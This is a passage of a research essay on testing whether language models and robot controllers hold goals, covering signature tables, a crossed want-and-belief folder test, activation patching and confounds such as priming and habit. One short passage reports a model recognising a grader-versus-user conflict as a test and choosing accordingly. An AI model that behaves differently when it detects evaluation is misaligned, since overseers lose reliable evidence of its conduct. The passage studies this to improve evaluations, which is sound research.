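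Animals may become passive after shocks they can't stop because they learn that they are helpless, or because passivity is the default response. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in standard shock experiments. Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks. If rats have to learn helplessness, these rats should not have become passive, because they had control. A day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which favours the default explanation. Researchers looking for goals in a language model also need tests in which a goal and a behavioural regularity would produce different results.

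### Seven signatures

The table gives seven signs that a system has a goal. "Schema model" refers to Cooper and Shallice's hierarchy, and "recurrent network" to Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network.

| Signature | Which views predict it | Test in a language model | What could imitate it | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists through distraction | Soar and the schema model; ACT-R, with lapses | Interrupt an agent with other work and see what it returns to | Rereading the instruction, or copying its own earlier actions | Tested in the simulated investment fund |
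| Stops on completion | Soar, ACT-R and the schema model; the recurrent network only at familiar points | Finish the job for the agent partway through | A learned reaction to a "done" message | No direct test in the fund, grid-world or couplet experiments |
| Recovers by new means | Soar, ACT-R and the schema model; situated action if its responses cover the case | Block the usual route | Good reactions to each new scene, as in Pengi | Partial: Haiku found another rhyme when "rabbit" was suppressed |
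| Changes when the represented outcome is swapped | Soar; ACT-R until a cue restores the old goal; the Goal Circuit model | Patch the outcome and leave the rest alone | A patch that carries an action or a procedure | Partial: planned words and function vectors |
| Responds to changed beliefs about means | Soar and model-based control | Teach the model that a different action brings the outcome | A general rule such as "do what graders prefer" | Tested with beliefs about graders |
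| Combines with a second goal | Soar, and Abel and Ho's account | Ask for two outcomes that need a new route | A combination the model has practised | Partial: function vectors combine operations, unreliably |
| Works across tasks | Soar | Find the state in one task and patch it into another | The same words appearing in both tasks | Partial: function vectors work in new prompts |

Dennett's view is missing because it predicts only behaviour.

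*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that an active goal needs a clear criterion for success and a way to track progress, and that people are much more likely to change their plan than to give up the goal. A system with a goal should therefore stop early if someone else finishes the job, and try another method if its usual one fails.

Suppose an agent has to rename 20 files, and someone else renames the last ten while it is working on the sixth. An agent that represents the finished result should stop after the tenth file, whereas one that has learned to issue one command per file will carry on. Researchers would have to make sure that the agent could see the folder's contents and that it didn't just stop at the first error message.

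Evidence from robots suggests that success on familiar tasks can hide a poor ability to recombine their parts. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied OpenVLA, a robot controller built on the language model Llama 2. In their simulated scene, only the instruction determined which of ten tasks the robot should do. When they combined familiar objects and places in new ways, the robot instead did a similar task from its training in 5 of 24 runs. In one case, the instruction named the cream cheese, but the robot put the bowl on the stove.

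They also changed the instruction partway through a task, and the robot followed the new one in 35% of 285 runs. The rate ranged from 0 of 24 runs to 24 of 24, depending on the two tasks involved. We'd expect less variation if the controller had a single goal entry that all its skills used, though some switches may also be physically harder than others.

### Crossing what a system wants with what it believes

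If a test changes only the outcome or only the beliefs, a system could pass it by imitating goal-directed behaviour. For example, *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that earlier devaluation experiments changed only rewards, so a system that used the successor representation could also pass them. A crossed design changes both the outcome and the beliefs.

Suppose an agent can open one of two folders, A or B. It wants either an invoice or a contract, and it believes either that A holds the invoice and B holds the contract, or the reverse. The table shows made-up probabilities that each of three kinds of system will choose A.

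| Wants | Believes A holds | Goal-directed system | Adds up responses to cues | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Invoice | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Invoice | Contract | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Contract | Invoice | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Contract | Contract | 90% | 18% | 90% |

The goal-directed system reverses its choice when only one factor changes and returns to the original choice when both do. The adding system responds to each factor separately. Its log-odds of choosing A, ln(p / (1 − p)), start at −1.5. They rise by 1.5 if it wants the invoice and by another 1.5 if it believes A holds the invoice.

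Let L stand for the log-odds of choosing A, with the wanted item first and the item in folder A second. The interaction between the two factors is

I = L(invoice, invoice) − L(invoice, contract) − L(contract, invoice) + L(contract, contract)

For the adding system, this is 1.5 − 0 − 0 − 1.5 = 0. For the goal-directed system, each term contributes about 2.2, so the total is 8.8. Changing the sizes of the adding system's responses would still give a total of 0, because learning that A holds the invoice always pushes the system in the same direction, whichever item is the target.

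Log-odds are safer than percentages here because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit, which can create an apparent interaction. Højmark and colleagues reported their main results in log-odds for a similar reason.

A lookup table with an entry for each of the four cases behaves exactly like the goal-directed system in those cases. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports a version of this problem in simulations of the two-step task. One simulated agent learned a fixed response to each combination of where it had just been and whether it had won, such as "after a win in this place, choose A". It never looked ahead, but standard analyses would have classified it as a planner.

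*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which both the rewards and the links between actions and places reverse from time to time, so no fixed response to the place of the last win works for long. An agent could still learn a larger table of responses that also included the current links.

Researchers can therefore train a system on the first three rows of the table and test it on the fourth. A goal-directed system should choose A. An adding system that had fitted the first three rows would have learned to lower its log-odds of choosing A by 4.4 for each change. After both changes they would be 2.2 − 8.8 = −6.6, so it would choose A about 0.1% of the time. A lookup table would have no entry for this case.

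Holding back one row isn't enough for a language model, because it has read many descriptions of people looking for things and could imitate them. The model could also match words, by choosing whichever folder appears in the same sentence as the wanted item. Invented items and beliefs that the agent has to infer would make both shortcuts harder. For example, the agent could read in one document that the accounts team packed folder A, and in another that the accounts team keeps the invoices. Researchers could reverse the belief by changing only what each team keeps.

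### Repeating the test inside the network

Researchers can run the same test on activations while keeping the instructions fixed. In the receiving run, the agent wants the invoice, believes A holds it, and chooses A. In the donor run, the agent wants the contract, believes A holds the contract, and also chooses A. Researchers then copy the state they think represents the goal, the one they think represents the belief, or both, from the donor run into the receiving run.

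| Copied from the donor run | What the agent now wants | What it believes A holds | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Invoice | Invoice | A |
| Goal | Contract | Invoice | B |
| Belief | Invoice | Contract | B |
| Goal and belief | Contract | Contract | A |

Both runs chose A, so a patch that only carried the donor's choice would change nothing. A patch that damaged the agent's reasoning might make it choose B, but adding a second patch shouldn't repair the damage. Random patches of the same size would be a further check. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, patching left the agent's move unchanged in all 144 control cases where both runs called for the same move. Those cases correspond to the last row, but testing the middle rows requires separating the goal from the belief.

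Researchers have so far done parts of this experiment in separate studies. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), amplifying a belief that a language model hadn't selected pushed its final decision towards that belief, while noise had no similar effect. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), researchers held the belief fixed and changed the desire from attending class to getting food, and the network's predictions shifted towards places that sell food. But they had built that network with separate channels for beliefs and desires, and it predicts where other agents will go.

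In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiments, an edit's success depended heavily on where and when it was made. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens in an early layer of OpenVLA redirected the robot in 12 of 18 runs. In the middle layers, fixed vectors and patches that acted only before the robot started choosing its movement failed in all 158 runs. In a late layer, patching every token of the movement worked in 15 of 18 runs. Someone who had tried only the middle layers might have concluded that the robot had no goal to edit.

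### When there seems to be a goal but isn't

A network can represent an outcome just because the instruction mentions it, whether or not it is the outcome to pursue. When Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA not to do particular tasks, it did the forbidden task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed tasks under ordinary instructions (78%). A probe detected the word "not" perfectly in an early layer, but a second probe, meant to detect the robot's goal, gave similar readings for "do X" and "do not do X". The goal probe also indicated the forbidden task in the 25 runs where the robot completed no task, so it was detecting which task the instruction named.

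Psychologists have a similar difficulty with priming, in which a word or image nudges people towards related behaviour. The prime might activate a goal or just an association. A meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2023), found signs of association for every kind of prime it covered. But lowering the value of the behaviour weakened the effect only when the prime was about behaviour, which suggests that goals have more control in those cases. A crossed test could use the same idea by sometimes asking the agent to leave the invoice unopened. If it then chooses the invoice's folder, it is responding to the mention of the invoice.

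Schulz and Scheuber raise the broader problem that a language model may be continuing a familiar kind of text. To check for this, they ask models from other developers to predict the result from the same input. They tried this on a 2025 study in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious after a relaxation text. Other models predicted both changes, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing the text.

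Any capable model could also predict all four choices in the written version of the folder test. This problem is less serious here, because even to continue a story about someone who needs a contract, a model has to work out which folder that person would open. It is still a good reason to prefer the version with activations, where the input is the same in every condition and so can't explain the difference in choices.

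To test for a goal acquired in training, Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model from before that training with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the copy makes the same choices as the trained model, reading about the behaviour is enough to produce it. Researchers must first check that the copy can use such a description. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none used a forecast or a told copy.

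A model may also detect that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues quote a case in which GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A researcher who looked only at that choice would have learned little about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

### When a real goal fails the tests

Practice can turn a goal-directed skill into responses that no longer depend on the goal. Schulz and Scheuber propose a test for this that resembles Adams's devaluation experiment with rats, but compares a briefly trained copy of an agent with one trained at length. If practice has produced a strong habit, only the copy with more training should keep pursuing the devalued outcome, even though it retains the information about which action produces which outcome. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should then make it sensitive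 to the outcome's value again. This works only if researchers can distinguish that pathway from the goal-directed one.

A goal may also influence the network only briefly. Okcu and colleagues found that their grid-world agent typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also stated a choice, the agent had almost always settled on it before stating it, typically about 500 tokens earlier. An edit made when the agent announces its move could therefore come too late to affect the choice, even if it targets the right state.

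If the goal is written in text, the model can reread it after researchers edit its activations, so they should also change the goal sentence in the prompt and any copies in the agent's own notes. If changing the text redirects the agent and the activation edit doesn't, the result shows where the goal is stored and isn't evidence that the agent has no goal.

Finally, the system may lack an ability the test requires. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that goal-directed action can fail because someone doesn't know what an action causes, doesn't value the outcome properly, or can't combine the two. In the folder test, researchers could ask the agent which folder holds the contract and which item it is supposed to find, then tell it directly to open B. If it passes all three checks but still opens the wrong folder in the original test,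 it probably failed to combine its knowledge of the contract's location with the goal of finding it.

Even then, the agent might succeed with more time. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. When asked what was too big for some jars, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A test that allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated what it could do.

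### Storing and stabilising a goal

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes criteria and intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". These are a useful addition to a list of behaviours because they address what keeps the behaviour aimed at the same result. Researchers could test storage by replacing the goal information and checking whether the system pursues the new goal. To test stabilisation, they could disturb the information slightly and see whether it recovers.

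Storage may be too strict a requirement, since the Sokoban network seemed to pursue its targets while storing little about where they were. Stabilisation can also make a goal harder to detect, because a system that quickly restores its original goal after an edit will fail the swap test. Researchers would need to watch for a brief change in behaviour followed by a return to the original behaviour.

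Storage and stability are also not enough to make a setting a goal. The Tower of Hanoi rule-follower could store three copies of its direction setting and correct any copy that differed from the other two. The setting would then be very stable, but it would still represent only which way the smallest disc moves next.

### Do human signatures fit language models?

Most of these signatures come from research on people and other animals, whereas most language models are transformers, a type of network that carries information between tokens through attention. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines' concepts differ from ours and that we need new words for them. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) accept that human terms are often useful, but warn that the assumptions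 behind them can hold research back.

The categories may not even fit other animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice represented how far they had got through a task's general structure, and conclude that the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A network that worked this way might behave flexibly and still have no separate representation of the outcome for researchers to swap.

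Millière and Rathkopf have the best reply. They use human abilities as a template for starting the search, but don't require a system to match the template to have the ability. A model that adds numbers by a strange but general method can add, unlike one that has memorised a huge table of sums. By the same reasoning, a language model that never forgets a suspended goal or takes time to retrieve it could still have goals, because forgetting and slow retrieval come from the limits of human memory. The crossed test assumes much less about psychology. Any system that chooses an action because it wants an outcome and believes the action leads to it should reverse its choice when either the desire or the belief changes.

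The researcher still has to decide what counts as the outcome, and the network may represent it differently. Suppose the folder agent's internal goal is "whatever the user asked for". The state encoding that goal would be the same whether the user wanted the invoice or the contract, so swapping it between runs would not change the agent's behaviour, even though the agent always pursued the right item. To redirect the agent, researchers would have to find and swap its record of the request.
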